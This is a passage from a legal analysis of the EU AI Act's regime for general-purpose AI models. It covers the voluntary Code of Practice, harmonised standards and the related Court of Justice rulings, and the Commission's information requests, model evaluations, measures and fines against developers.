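The usual reply to this objection is that the Code is voluntary and, according to a statement quoted by Paul, Weiss, imposes no "additional burdens". This answers much of the objection in law, because a company that dislikes a commitment can refuse to sign and show compliance in another way. It is less convincing in practice, because the Commission has suggested that companies outside the Code compare their measures with it. Those companies may therefore have to explain why they did not use external evaluation, even though the Act does not clearly require it.

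A better reply relies on the words "state of the art" in Article 55. A company's own testers may have commercial reasons to overlook problems, or may share their colleagues' blind spots. If research shows that outside evaluators find dangers that internal teams miss, a purely internal evaluation might no longer reflect the state of the art. Recital 114 is compatible with this argument, since "as appropriate" does not leave the choice to the provider's preference. But the argument depends on evidence about the particular model and risk, so it supports external evaluation in many cases rather than a rule requiring it in every case.

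A signatory may skip external evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Broadly, this means the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and raises no materially different danger. An older reference model qualifies even if no one assessed it under the Code, as long as the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A company may also proceed without external evaluators if it searched early and could not appoint anyone qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The position paper had proposed encouraging external evaluation only if the company also lacked expertise of its own. The final text does not include that condition, so even a company with excellent internal testers normally has to bring in others.

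The paper's other objections fared differently:

- It opposed prescribing credentials for internal testers, such as a doctorate. The final text describes its list of qualifications as "indicative" and accepts three years of relevant work experience.
- It opposed a separate report on each model's risks four weeks after the company notified the Commission. The final text does not require one.
- It wanted to remove near misses, which are situations that could have become serious incidents but did not. The final text keeps them, but mainly as information for risk assessments and as background in reports on actual incidents.

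A company that has not signed the Code can probably comply with Article 55 without external evaluation if it can show that its own testing was equally good. A signatory could make the same argument about the Act, but it would also have to explain why it broke its commitment. The preamble leaves some room for such arguments, stating that companies may find more efficient methods with equal or better safety results and that these merit "consideration for wider adoption".

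### Who interprets the Code

Many of the measures depend on words such as "appropriate" and "adequate", so the Code needs interpretation, and its preamble includes some rules for this. Signatories agree to read every commitment in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. If a measure has two plausible meanings, the one that controls the risk better should therefore usually prevail, even if it costs the company more. Where the Act defines a term, that definition takes priority over anything in the Code.

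Signatories also agree to interpret the chapter "in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act". This gives the guidance more influence over them than over other providers. Any provider can argue that the Office's reading is wrong, but signatories have also promised to follow the guidance when interpreting their commitments. That promise does not cover guidance that adds a wholly new duty, because such guidance would no longer be interpretation.

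The drafters' own explanations have less authority. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial website by one of the vice-chairs, presents an explainer and two sets of answers to common questions, all written by chairs and vice-chairs. These are useful evidence of what the drafters meant, but neither the Commission nor a court has to follow them.

In a joint statement on the Future of Life Institute's site, the chairs and vice-chairs say they wrote the chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to comply with the rules on systemic risk. They warn that hundreds of models could exceed the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years and urge the Commission to adjust its approach. A small company that crossed the threshold with an unexceptional model could cite this statement to argue for a lighter application of the Code. The preamble would support that argument better,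 since it calls for measures in proportion to the risk and for simpler ways for smaller companies to comply.

The Commission interprets the Code more informally through its published questions and answers and the taskforce of signatories. Some of the answers deal with practical matters. In one, the Commission explains that a company may sign the chapter even if it has no model with systemic risk and does not plan to develop one. The Commission can easily update such answers, which suits a fast-moving field but makes them a less stable basis for a company's plans.

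### The October 2026 report on Commitment 8

On 28 October 2026 the Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a much more systematic interpretation of one part of the Code, Commitment 8, which concerns responsibility for systemic risk within a company. The paper also examines what companies should prioritise when carrying out the commitment.

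The commitment has three measures. Under Measure 8.1, a company assigns four responsibilities:

- overseeing how the company manages systemic risk
- owning the risks, which means managing them day to day and responding to incidents
- supporting and monitoring the people who do that work
- providing assurance to the board, or a similar body, that the system works

Measure 8.2 requires the company to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 requires a "healthy risk culture", in which, for example, employees can challenge decisions about risk.

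The report concentrates on Measure 8.1, where it finds the greatest need for clarification. It follows the ordinary methods of legal interpretation, looking first at the literal meaning, then at the surrounding text and related law, and finally at the purpose. It also applies two general principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile* (reading a rule so that it has a practical effect). It then relates the three measures to best practice in other safety-critical industries. On this basis, it recommends priorities for each measure and provides a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

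Under Measure 8.1, a company is presumed to have fulfilled the measure if it adopts all of the listed arrangements and they suit its risks. One of these arrangements is that the executive in charge of monitoring risks does not also run research or product development. If a company's head of research also monitors the risks of the models that the research team builds, the company does not qualify for the presumption. Read literally, however, the list describes one sufficient way to fulfil the measure, so the company may still show that another arrangement suits its structure.

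The surrounding text makes that harder, because the Code treats owning a risk and monitoring it as separate responsibilities, and monitoring is meant to catch mistakes the owner has missed. A head of research who monitors the team's own work is badly placed to catch them. Proportionality might excuse a start-up with very few managers, and the Code has lighter arrangements for small companies. A large developer would probably need a strong independent check elsewhere, such as an audit team that reports directly to the board.

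The report has modest legal weight. The AI Office is part of DG CNECT, so companies have good reason to expect officials to take the checklist seriously. But the report is a study of how to interpret a voluntary commitment, and its abstract describes what the measures require of "providers", although they bind only signatories. It is also doubtful that the preamble requires signatories to follow the report, because the preamble refers to AI Office guidance on the Act, and this is a departmental report on the Code.

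A company that completed the checklist would have useful evidence that it took Commitment 8 seriously. It would have a weaker claim to legitimate expectations than a company that followed the Commission's guidelines, because recommendations on what to prioritise are not a promise about enforcement. Ignoring the checklist would not in itself breach the Act. Article 55 does not mention boards, audit teams or risk officers, so the Commission would have to show that poor organisation had left the company unable to assess and mitigate its systemic risks.

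## Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

Following the Code does not give a provider a presumption of conformity, although complying with a harmonised standard would. No such standard exists for general-purpose models, and work on one does not appear to have begun.

The EU has used harmonised standards to regulate products for decades. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about maladministration by EU institutions, the European Commission traces the method to the "New Approach" of 1985. Under this approach, legislation sets only "essential requirements", and European standards supply the technical detail. A law might require that toys for small children have no parts they could choke on, and a standard would give the dimensions of a test cylinder that no loose part may fit inside.

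### From request to presumption

A standard gains legal effect in six steps:

1. The Commission consults the AI Board and stakeholders, then sends a standardisation request to one or more of the three European standards bodies. The request identifies the legal duties to cover and sets a deadline. The bodies may turn it down.
2. A technical committee writes a draft. For the AI Act this is Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. Experts join through their national standards bodies.
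3. The drafters add an annex that matches the clauses of the standard to provisions of the Act.
4. The draft goes out for public comment, and the national standards bodies vote on the final text. If it passes, CEN and CENELEC publish it.
5. The Commission assesses whether the standard fulfils the request and protects people as well as the Act requires.
6. If it is satisfied, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal. The presumption of conformity starts then.

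*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) stresses that a standard's legal effect comes from its citation in the Official Journal. A finished standard that the Commission has not cited may be good engineering advice, but following it gives no presumption of conformity.

The annex to a harmonised standard, usually called Annex Z, is important because a standard supports a presumption of conformity only for the duties it covers, and the annex shows companies and officials which duties those are. If the annex links a clause on encryption to the duty of adequate cybersecurity, a company knows that following the clause supports a presumption that it meets that duty. A vague annex weakens the presumption and makes lawsuits more likely.

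The Commission often uses outside consultants to assess standards in other fields, but for the AI Act it has decided to use its own staff at the AI Office, with help from its research service. They will apply a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC, under which tests should be reproducible, requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and standards should avoid interpreting legal requirements. The last criterion cannot be followed literally, because nobody can write a test for "adequate" cybersecurity without deciding what is adequate. It makes more sense as a warning against clauses that paraphrase the law instead of specifying something technical.

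### What the Act presumes

Article 40(1), in the text consolidated by Osborne Clarke, grants the presumption of conformity to general-purpose models that conform to all or part of a cited harmonised standard. The presumption extends to the obligations in Sections 2 and 3 of Chapter V (Articles 53 to 55), so a standard could cover documentation, copyright policies, model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity.

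The presumption does not cover Section 1 of the chapter, which deals with classifying models and notifying the Commission about them. No standard could create a presumption that a company's model lacks systemic risk, or that the company did not become a provider by fine-tuning someone else's model. Companies will still need the Commission's guidelines for those questions, even after standards are published.

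Article 40 grants the presumption of conformity to models, but most of the duties in Articles 53 and 55 concern the provider's conduct, such as reporting incidents on time, rather than properties of the model. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) resolve this mismatch by granting the presumption to providers.

### How the Commission could rebut it

According to the European Commission's FAQ on standards, the presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to disprove conformity. For Chapter V, that authority is the Commission.

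Suppose a cited standard required companies to send a first report within five days of discovering a serious incident, and a developer reported on what was, by its own account, the fourth day. The Commission could still show that the developer had not followed the standard, perhaps because its engineers had known about the incident for a month. It could also show that the standard did not cover the duty in dispute, for example if the developer relied on a clause about deadlines but its report left out what the model had done.

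The Commission would find it much harder to argue that the standard itself fell short of the Act, because it had examined and approved the text. A better route is the formal objection procedure in the EU's standardisation law, Regulation 1025/2012. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a cited standard, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. A developer that had followed the standard before a withdrawal should be in a strong position for that period, because it could rely on a presumption in the Act itself, whereas a developer that followed the guidelines has to argue from general principles such as legitimate expectations.

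### Why a standard stays voluntary

A developer that took seven days to report would miss the standard's deadline but would not necessarily breach the Act. Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay", and the developer could try to show that seven days met that requirement in the circumstances. Articles 53 and 55 allow "alternative adequate means of compliance".

In *Public.Resource.Org*, a 2024 case on access to standards, the Court of Justice accepted that businesses may find it difficult or even impossible to prove conformity without following a harmonised standard, for example through an individual expert report, because of the cost and administrative work. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, a company selling a high-risk biometric system may assess the system itself only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications in full. Otherwise, an outside body must do it.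 Chapter V has no such rule for general-purpose models, so a developer that did not follow a standard would lose the presumption of conformity but would not face an extra procedure.

### High-risk standards are late

The standards now in preparation are for high-risk AI systems. They cover ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The Commission first requested them in 2023 (M/593), before the legislators had adopted the Act, and replaced that request in 2025 (M/613).

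The work has gone slowly. In February 2025 Commission officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an "exceptional package of measures" to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, with a small group of experts finishing six of the most delayed drafts. The Commission had cited none of the standards by February 2026, and even a standard delivered on time has to pass the Commission's review. The preamble to the July 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the delay as one reason why compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

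The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, a widely known international standard for managing AI within an organisation, as a way to meet the Act's rules on quality management. It rejected the standard because of "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the purpose of the management system. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is therefore some evidence that a developer is well organised, but it does not give the developer a presumption of conformity with the Act.

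### General-purpose models have no standard

M/613 does not cover Chapter V. The European Commission states that the standards under development "focus specifically on high-risk AI systems". In *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in November 2025 that the Commission was delaying standards for general-purpose models to test the Code in practice first, and that companies might lack legal certainty until at least 2030. As of December 2026, the Commission appears not to have requested such standards, so it has no draft to assess or cite.

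A developer may find some of the standards for high-risk systems useful. It could follow the cybersecurity standard and offer this as evidence that its model is adequately protected. But that standard's annex will map its clauses to the duties for high-risk systems, so the developer would get no presumption of conformity with Article 55.

Article 40(2) requires the Commission to issue standardisation requests "without undue delay" for the high-risk requirements and, "as applicable", for the duties in Chapter V. A developer could argue that a two-year wait for the Chapter V requests is an undue delay. The Commission would probably reply that "as applicable" lets it decide when a standard is worthwhile, and that the Act provides for codes of practice in the meantime. That reply is reasonable for now, but it would be less persuasive if the wait lasted until 2030.

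For a short time it was unclear whether this duty still existed. The July 2026 amendment gave Article 40(2) a new subparagraph on standards that help companies comply with the Act and other product laws together. Osborne Clarke noted in a footnote that this subparagraph might have replaced the whole paragraph, including the part on general-purpose models. The official text published by the European Parliament and Council says that the subparagraph "is added", so the duty remains.

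There are practical reasons to wait. A standard depends on methods that independent testers can repeat with the same results. Bisconti and Galisai explain that this is difficult for AI because the same model can answer the same question differently each time, small changes in the data can greatly reduce its performance, and developers update models often. They suggest that a test should count as reproducible if the measured property stays stable under controlled variation, even when the outputs differ. This definition would help with testing accuracy, but it is harder to apply to a search for unexpected dangerous behaviour, where testers try things nobody has tried before.

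The European Commission's standardisation request M/613 (*standardisation request ai act main document and annexes*) refers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", the benchmark for high-risk systems. Standards committees are good at recording what experts generally acknowledge. But Article 55 refers only to the "state of the art", and if that is more demanding, a standard on model evaluation could be out of date by the time the Commission cites it.

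The Commission could not simply turn the Code into a standard either. Under the checklist for standards, requirements should cover a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. Much of the Safety and Security chapter covers competence and resources, such as the qualifications of testers and the staff and money available for managing risk. The chapter also lets each company define its own risk tiers, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that standards leave no room for arbitrary choices. Either the checklist would have to change or a standard would have to cover less than the Code does.

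### Common specifications

If the standards bodies fail to deliver, Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself. These are technical rules in an implementing act. The Commission may adopt them only if it has already requested a standard and one of four things has happened:

- none of the standards bodies accepted the request
- they missed the deadline
- the standards they produced do not deal adequately with fundamental rights
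- the standards do not comply with the request

The Official Journal must also contain no reference to a standard on the same duties, and the Commission must not expect to publish such a reference within a reasonable period.

Following a common specification creates the same presumption as following a standard. Departing from a specification is harder than departing from a standard, because Article 41(5) requires the provider to "duly justify" that its own solution is at least equivalent. Once the Commission cites a standard that covers the same duties, it must repeal the overlapping specification.

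Because the Commission has apparently never requested a standard for Chapter V, it cannot yet adopt common specifications for general-purpose models. For now, it can write binding detail for them only under Article 56(9), which lets it adopt common rules if it finds the Code inadequate. It can already adopt common specifications for high-risk systems, since the standards for those are late. When the European Ombudsman asked whether it would consider using common specifications to replace deficient standards, the Commission answered that it was not planning any "at this stage" but might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and that it would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory.

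| | Code of Practice | Harmonised standard | Common specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Independent experts | European standards bodies | The Commission |
| Effect of following it | Provider may rely on it to demonstrate compliance | Presumption of conformity | Presumption of conformity |
| What a provider must show if it does something else | Adequate alternative means | Adequate alternative means | A solution at least equivalent |
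| Position for general-purpose models | In use since August 2025 | Apparently not requested | Unavailable without a prior request for a standard |

### What a standard would do to the Code

Articles 53 and 55 let providers rely on a code "until a harmonised standard is published". This short phrase leaves several things open.

"Published" could refer to the day CEN and CENELEC release the standard or to the day the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, which could be months later. The standard would not give a presumption of conformity until the later date. If the earlier date counted, signatories would lose the Code as a way of showing compliance before they could rely on the standard instead. Recital 117 of the Act mentions a standard that is both published and "assessed as suitable", which supports the later date.

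The first harmonised standard might cover only cybersecurity. Read literally, the phrase "until a harmonised standard is published" would then end reliance on the Code for every duty in Article 55, including incident reporting, which the standard would not cover. It is more sensible to end reliance only for the duties the standard covers, since Article 55 limits the presumption of conformity in the same way.

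Even then, a signatory could keep its measures and present them as alternative adequate means of compliance. But officials could compare those measures with the standard, and if it were stricter than the Code, they would ask why the signatory had not met it.

### James Elliott and the power to interpret standards

The Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act, but it was long uncertain whether this authority extended to standards written by private bodies. A contract dispute over a building in Dublin settled the question. James Elliott Construction had built a youth centre there using crushed stone supplied by Irish Asphalt. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and after the building was finished, its floors and ceilings cracked so badly that it became unusable. The builder paid for the repairs and sued Irish Asphalt for breach of contract.

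The stone was supposed to meet an Irish standard that implemented a European harmonised standard. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether the EU court could interpret the European standard and whether that standard determined the outcome of the contract claim.

In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), the Court of Justice held that it could interpret a harmonised standard because such a standard "forms part of EU law" once the Commission has published its reference. A private organisation had written the standard, but the Commission had initiated and supervised the work under a directive that set the essential requirements. The Court reached this conclusion even though manufacturers could prove conformity by other means.

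The Court held, however, that the standard did not bind the Irish courts on how to test whether the stone met the builder's contract. The directive presumed that a conforming product was fit for use in order to help goods move freely within the EU. That presumption did not determine whether the stone was of the quality the buyer was entitled to expect.

Under the ruling, if a model developer and the Commission disagreed about a clause in a future standard, the Court could be asked to interpret it, so neither CEN nor the Commission could settle its meaning finally. The presumption might also be of little use to the developer against a customer who sued under a contract that promised a secure model. The court hearing that case could find that the model was not secure enough for the contract, even if the developer had fully followed the cybersecurity standard.

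### Public.Resource.Org and access to standards

Standards bodies hold copyright in their standards and sell copies. In 2018 two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, three on toy safety and one on testing for the release of nickel. The Commission refused, arguing that disclosure would harm CEN's commercial interests, and the General Court upheld the refusal.

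The Court of Justice reversed that judgment in March 2024 and annulled the refusal. It held that the standards formed part of EU law, so the rule of law required that people be able to read them. It reasoned that people protected by a law must be able to check whether those with duties under it comply. The Court therefore found an overriding public interest in disclosure. It did not decide whether copyright can protect harmonised standards, and it did not order the Commission to put them all online.

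If the European Commission cites a standard for general-purpose models, a small developer, a customer or a journalist should therefore be able to obtain the text. The Commission accepts this for cited standards but not for drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, which it says are not part of EU law because they have no legal effects. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho observed that the Court had taken no position on minutes and lists of participants.

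### Do private bodies decide what the law means?

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 about how JTC 21 works. It argued that a few large companies dominate the committee, even though the committee's standards will have legal effect and may affect fundamental rights. It wanted the minutes, the experts' affiliations and the clients of any consultants among them to be public.

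The Commission replied that, according to a March 2025 questionnaire, more than half of the experts in JTC 21 were independent or came from civil society, public authorities or academia. This does not fully answer the complaint. The "independents" may include consultants, and a headcount does not show who does the drafting. The Commission also says that it holds no official statistics and that the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. Its stronger point is that trade unions, consumers and small businesses have representatives in the committee, partly funded by the EU. The organisation for small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management.

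Industry also has knowledge that the committee needs. The Commission rejected the idea of applying its conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups to JTC 21, because the rules would keep out companies that build AI systems. The problem would be greater for general-purpose models, since only a handful of companies have experience running the most capable ones, and those companies would have to follow the standard.

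The Commission has several ways to control the standards. It decides what to request and receives a progress report every six months. At the time of its reply, seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, where they attend meetings and explain the Act but do not draft or vote. The Commission can refuse to cite a poor standard, and the Parliament and the member states can object after citation. Following *James Elliott*, the Commission also moved the references to standards from the notices section of the Official Journal to the legislation section.

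These controls work best against a standard that clearly falls short of the Act, and less well where the Act allows a range of answers. For example, several incident-reporting deadlines might count as "without undue delay", and several levels of protection as "adequate". The European Commission says that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard fulfils the legal requirements, so the committee would choose within that range. Its choice would carry a presumption of conformity, and anyone who thought it too lenient would have to persuade the Commission, the Parliament, a government or a court to act.

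Harmonised standards give private bodies real influence over how the law is read, but not the power to decide what it means, because the Court can reject their reading and companies can depart from it. Giving them this influence is more objectionable for some subjects than for others. Engineers are well placed to choose an encryption method, but how much risk of a catastrophe the public should accept is a political question, which a committee that meets in private has no special claim to answer.

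The European Ombudsman took a similar view of the procedure. Her decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, found no maladministration and concluded that standards undergo "meaningful substantive review" before the Commission approves them. But she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness and made several suggestions.

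The legislators may soon have a chance to go further. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reported in October that the Commission has proposed a new regulation on European standardisation to replace the one that Articles 40 and 41 rely on.

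## What the Commission can do to a developer that departs from its reading

No harmonised standard exists for general-purpose models, so a developer cannot rely on a presumption of conformity if the Commission thinks it has misread the Act. Disregarding the guidelines or the Code is not itself an infringement, but the Commission can question the developer, test its models and ask it to change or withdraw them. It can also fine a developer that refuses to answer or to give access, even if the developer's reading of the disputed duty later proves correct.

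Suppose a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion has not signed the Code. It uses only its own staff to test its most capable model, because it reads Article 55 as letting the provider choose the testers. The Commission thinks the duty to use state-of-the-art methods requires outside evaluators in this case.

### How a case begins

Under Article 88, national authorities may ask the Commission to use its powers over model providers when they need help with their own tasks.

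The AI Office can also act on complaints. Companies that build AI systems on someone else's model may complain that its provider has infringed Articles 53 to 55. The Commission announced a channel for these complaints in *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) on 31 July. Mätzler reports that the Office has also launched a general complaint tool and a whistleblower tool. The developer in the example could therefore come to the Office's attention through a customer or one of its own testers.

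### Requests for information

The Commission's mildest formal power, under Article 91, is to request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Its request must state the legal basis, the purpose, the information required, the deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. A provider may let its lawyers reply, but it remains fully responsible for what they send.

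The Office could ask the developer in the example to say who tested its model, what the testers found and why no outsiders took part. The developer can defend its reading of Article 55 in its reply, but it cannot withhold the facts on the grounds that the Commission's reading is wrong.

According to Mätzler, the first letters under this power had the title "Simple request for information". EU competition law, under Regulation 1/2003, distinguishes a simple request from a request by formal decision. A company may leave a simple request unanswered without risking a fine, though it must not give incorrect or misleading answers. A decision obliges it to reply. The AI Act does not make this distinction for information requests, and its penalties are higher:

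| What the company does | Simple request in competition law | Decision in competition law | Request under Article 91 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not reply | No fine | Up to 1% of turnover, plus possible daily penalties | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Gives a misleading reply | Up to 1% of turnover | Up to 1% of turnover, plus possible daily penalties | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

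The Commission nevertheless seems to be following the two steps of competition law. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, an August 2026 report based on an interview with Commissioner Henna Virkkunen, says that if a company does not answer a request, the Commission can send a new one, and the company then risks a fine for not replying.

It would be unwise to rely on this and ignore the first letter, because Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with "a request" and doesn't require a second one. The company would have a partial defence that might reduce the fine, since the only fines that Article 91 requires the letter to mention are those for bad answers, and a title borrowed from competition law suggests that a reply is optional. But ignoring the letter would also give the Office a reason to look more closely at the company.

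### Evaluations and access to the model

If a developer's answers to an information request are insufficient to assess compliance, the AI Office may evaluate the model under Article 92. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. The Act does not require it to request information before a systemic-risk evaluation. In both cases it must consult the AI Board, but it does not need the Board's consent.

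*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a binding measure on procedure, sets out what access means. The Commission requests access by a decision that specifies the technical means and the deadline. It may ask for the source code, the model's weights and its hosting infrastructure, and its testers may get every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It may also require the provider to switch off logging of the testers' activity, which makes it harder for the provider to learn which dangers the Commission is looking for and adjust the model to pass.

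In the example, the developer and the Commission disagree about whether internal testing is good enough in principle. An evaluation would give them evidence about how well the developer's testing worked. If the Commission's testers quickly found a serious danger that the developer's staff had missed, the developer would have trouble arguing that its testing reflected the state of the art. If they found nothing new, the developer's position would be stronger.

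### Changing, restricting or withdrawing a model

Article 93 lets the Commission request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54
- mitigation of a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern"
- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it

The first item omits Article 55, which contains the duties most likely to cause serious disputes. On a literal reading, the Commission could ask a developer to rewrite its copyright policy immediately, but would have to evaluate the model before asking for better protection against systemic risks. The Commission could cite a recital, reproduced by SpringLex, that says compliance with "the obligations" should be enforceable through requests for appropriate measures, without excluding any, but a recital cannot add an article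 to an explicit list. The omission matters less in practice because the Commission can still demand information about an Article 55 duty and fine a company for breaching it.

A request to withdraw a model has the most serious consequences of these measures but requires no prior evaluation. The developer could object that EU law requires proportionality, so the Commission should have tried a milder measure first. That objection would be strong if, for example, a filter or a limit on certain users would have dealt with the danger. A company can comply by cutting off access if it keeps the model on its own servers. If it has published the weights, it can stop distributing them but cannot retrieve the copies that people have already downloaded.

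Article 93 calls the Commission's demands requests, but a company that refuses one can be fined. The Act is less clear about what happens if the company pays the fine and still refuses. Article 101's rules for setting the amount of a penalty refer to "periodic penalty payments", which normally accumulate for each day of non-compliance, but its first paragraph gives the Commission power to impose only fines.

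The procedural regulation also lets the Commission act more quickly in urgent cases. Before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, it may order interim measures by decision, including one that keeps a model off the market. It needs only a "prima facie" finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence appears at first sight to show one. The Commission could base that finding largely on its own published reading of the Act, so a developer might have to delay a release before any court had considered whether that reading was right.

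A developer in that position could challenge the interim measure itself. Article 101(6) authorises the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for fine proceedings, and a power to block a release does not obviously fit that description. The Commission would probably answer that Article 93 already allows it to seek restrictions on a model and that the regulation only sets out how to act in an emergency. The developer's objection has some force, because Article 93 lets the Commission request a restriction, while the regulation lets it order one.

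### Settling a dispute without deciding who was right

If, during a structured dialogue, a provider of a model with systemic risk offers to take mitigation measures, the Commission may also make those commitments binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

The developer in the example might agree to bring in outside evaluators for its next three models. It would avoid a fine, and neither side would have to prove its reading of Article 55. But a practice that had been voluntary for the company would become a legal obligation. If it broke its commitments, the Commission could reopen any fine proceedings it had closed. The commitments would not bind other developers, but those developers would learn what it takes to satisfy the Commission. A few settlements of this kind could make the Commission's reading normal industry practice without giving the Court of Justice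 a chance to correct it.

### Fines

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies to providers with turnover above €500 million, and the €15 million limit to those with less.

| Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million |
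| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |

So the developer in the example could face a fine of up to €600 million. For the smallest company in the table, the maximum is 15% of turnover. Article 101 doesn't set a lower maximum for small companies, although every fine must be proportionate and reflect the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement.

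The Commission may fine a developer for infringing the Act, mishandling an information request, failing to carry out a requested measure, or denying access for an evaluation. Only the first ground requires the Commission to prove that the developer breached a duty such as those in Article 55. To fine a developer for using only its own testers, the Commission would have to show that Article 55 required more, but it could fine a developer for refusing a lawful request for access without showing this.

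The Commission must also show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The developer might reply that it took legal advice and honestly believed its reading was correct. In *Schenker*, a 2013 competition case, the Court of Justice held that a company could not escape a fine by showing that its lawyers had wrongly advised it that its conduct was lawful. If the Court took the same approach to the AI Act, a sincere mistake would not prevent a fine. The published guidelines would weaken the defence further, because a developer that knew how the Commission read a duty could hardly say it had no warning. If the text was unclear, the developer could still ask for a smaller fine.

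Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond in writing. The company may see the documents behind the findings. Its outside lawyers and experts, who are bound by confidentiality terms, can normally see the whole file except the authorities' internal papers. If the Commission imposes a fine, the EU courts can cancel, reduce or increase it.

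According to the German text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission has five years to do this from the infringement, or from the end of a continuing one. Each information request restarts the period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. A company that answers a request and hears nothing for two years therefore cannot assume that the Commission has accepted its reading.

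It is unclear whether the Commission can fine a developer for a breach during the year before 2 August 2026, when the duties applied but Article 101's fines did not. The developer could argue that nobody should be fined for conduct that carried no fine at the time. That argument looks strong if the breach ended before that date, but it would not protect a developer that was still in breach afterwards.

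### What signatories gain

Companies that sign the Code mainly have to show that they adhere to it, while others have to explain their own measures. The European Commission warns in its guidelines that companies outside the Code may also get more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. On its policy page about the guidelines, the Commission says the Office will support all providers but "especially" signatories.

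The developer in the example would have to justify both its reading of Article 55 and the quality of its tests. A signatory that used outside evaluators as the Code requires would mostly have to show that it had followed the Code. A signatory should also expect fewer surprise questions, but because the Office routinely receives signatories' frameworks and model reports, it will more easily notice when one breaks a commitment.

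Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments made in a code of practice into account when it sets a fine, but does not say whether they should reduce the fine. The natural reading is that a company that signed a code and made a serious effort to follow it should get a smaller fine than one that did neither. A signatory that knowingly broke its commitments should get less credit, and those commitments could be evidence that it knew what it should have done.

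The difference in treatment is easier to justify for questions than for fines. The Office knows less about a company that files no model reports, so it has a reason to ask more questions. It has no such reason to impose a higher fine purely because a company declined to sign a voluntary document. The Act permits a discount for commitments, but if the discount became very large, companies outside the Code could argue that the Commission was penalising them for a lawful choice. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed, so only a few companies could make this argument.

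### The first requests, August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce Chapter V. Some accounts give a later date, such as 1 September in Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026). Mills probably confused sending the requests with announcing them, since the Commission confirmed them at its midday press briefing on 1 September, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act a más de 30* (2026). Euractiv reported on 26 August that the requests had gone out "this week", which fits the earlier date. Mätzler, who gives 24 August, is also best placed to know, because his firm represents model providers in the EU.

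Euractiv applies the figure of more than 30 companies to the Commission's questions about copyright, which went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. The Commission separately asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety and security. Virkkunen did not name these developers. She said the Commission had not written to every provider because it had been in close dialogue with some of them for months. Some companies seem to have avoided a formal letter for now by cooperating.

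The security questions covered four subjects:

- how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor AI can steal a model
- how much access they give to external evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

Article 55 explicitly mentions only the first of these. The Code's Safety and Security chapter deals at length with external evaluators and monitoring after release. The Commission did not declare these practices compulsory by asking about them, and Article 91 allows it to ask for any information it needs. But a company that gives outsiders no access now has to explain why, whether or not it signed the Code.

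According to Mätzler, the Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way", although the Act requires only adequate means of complying with Articles 53 and 55.

### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

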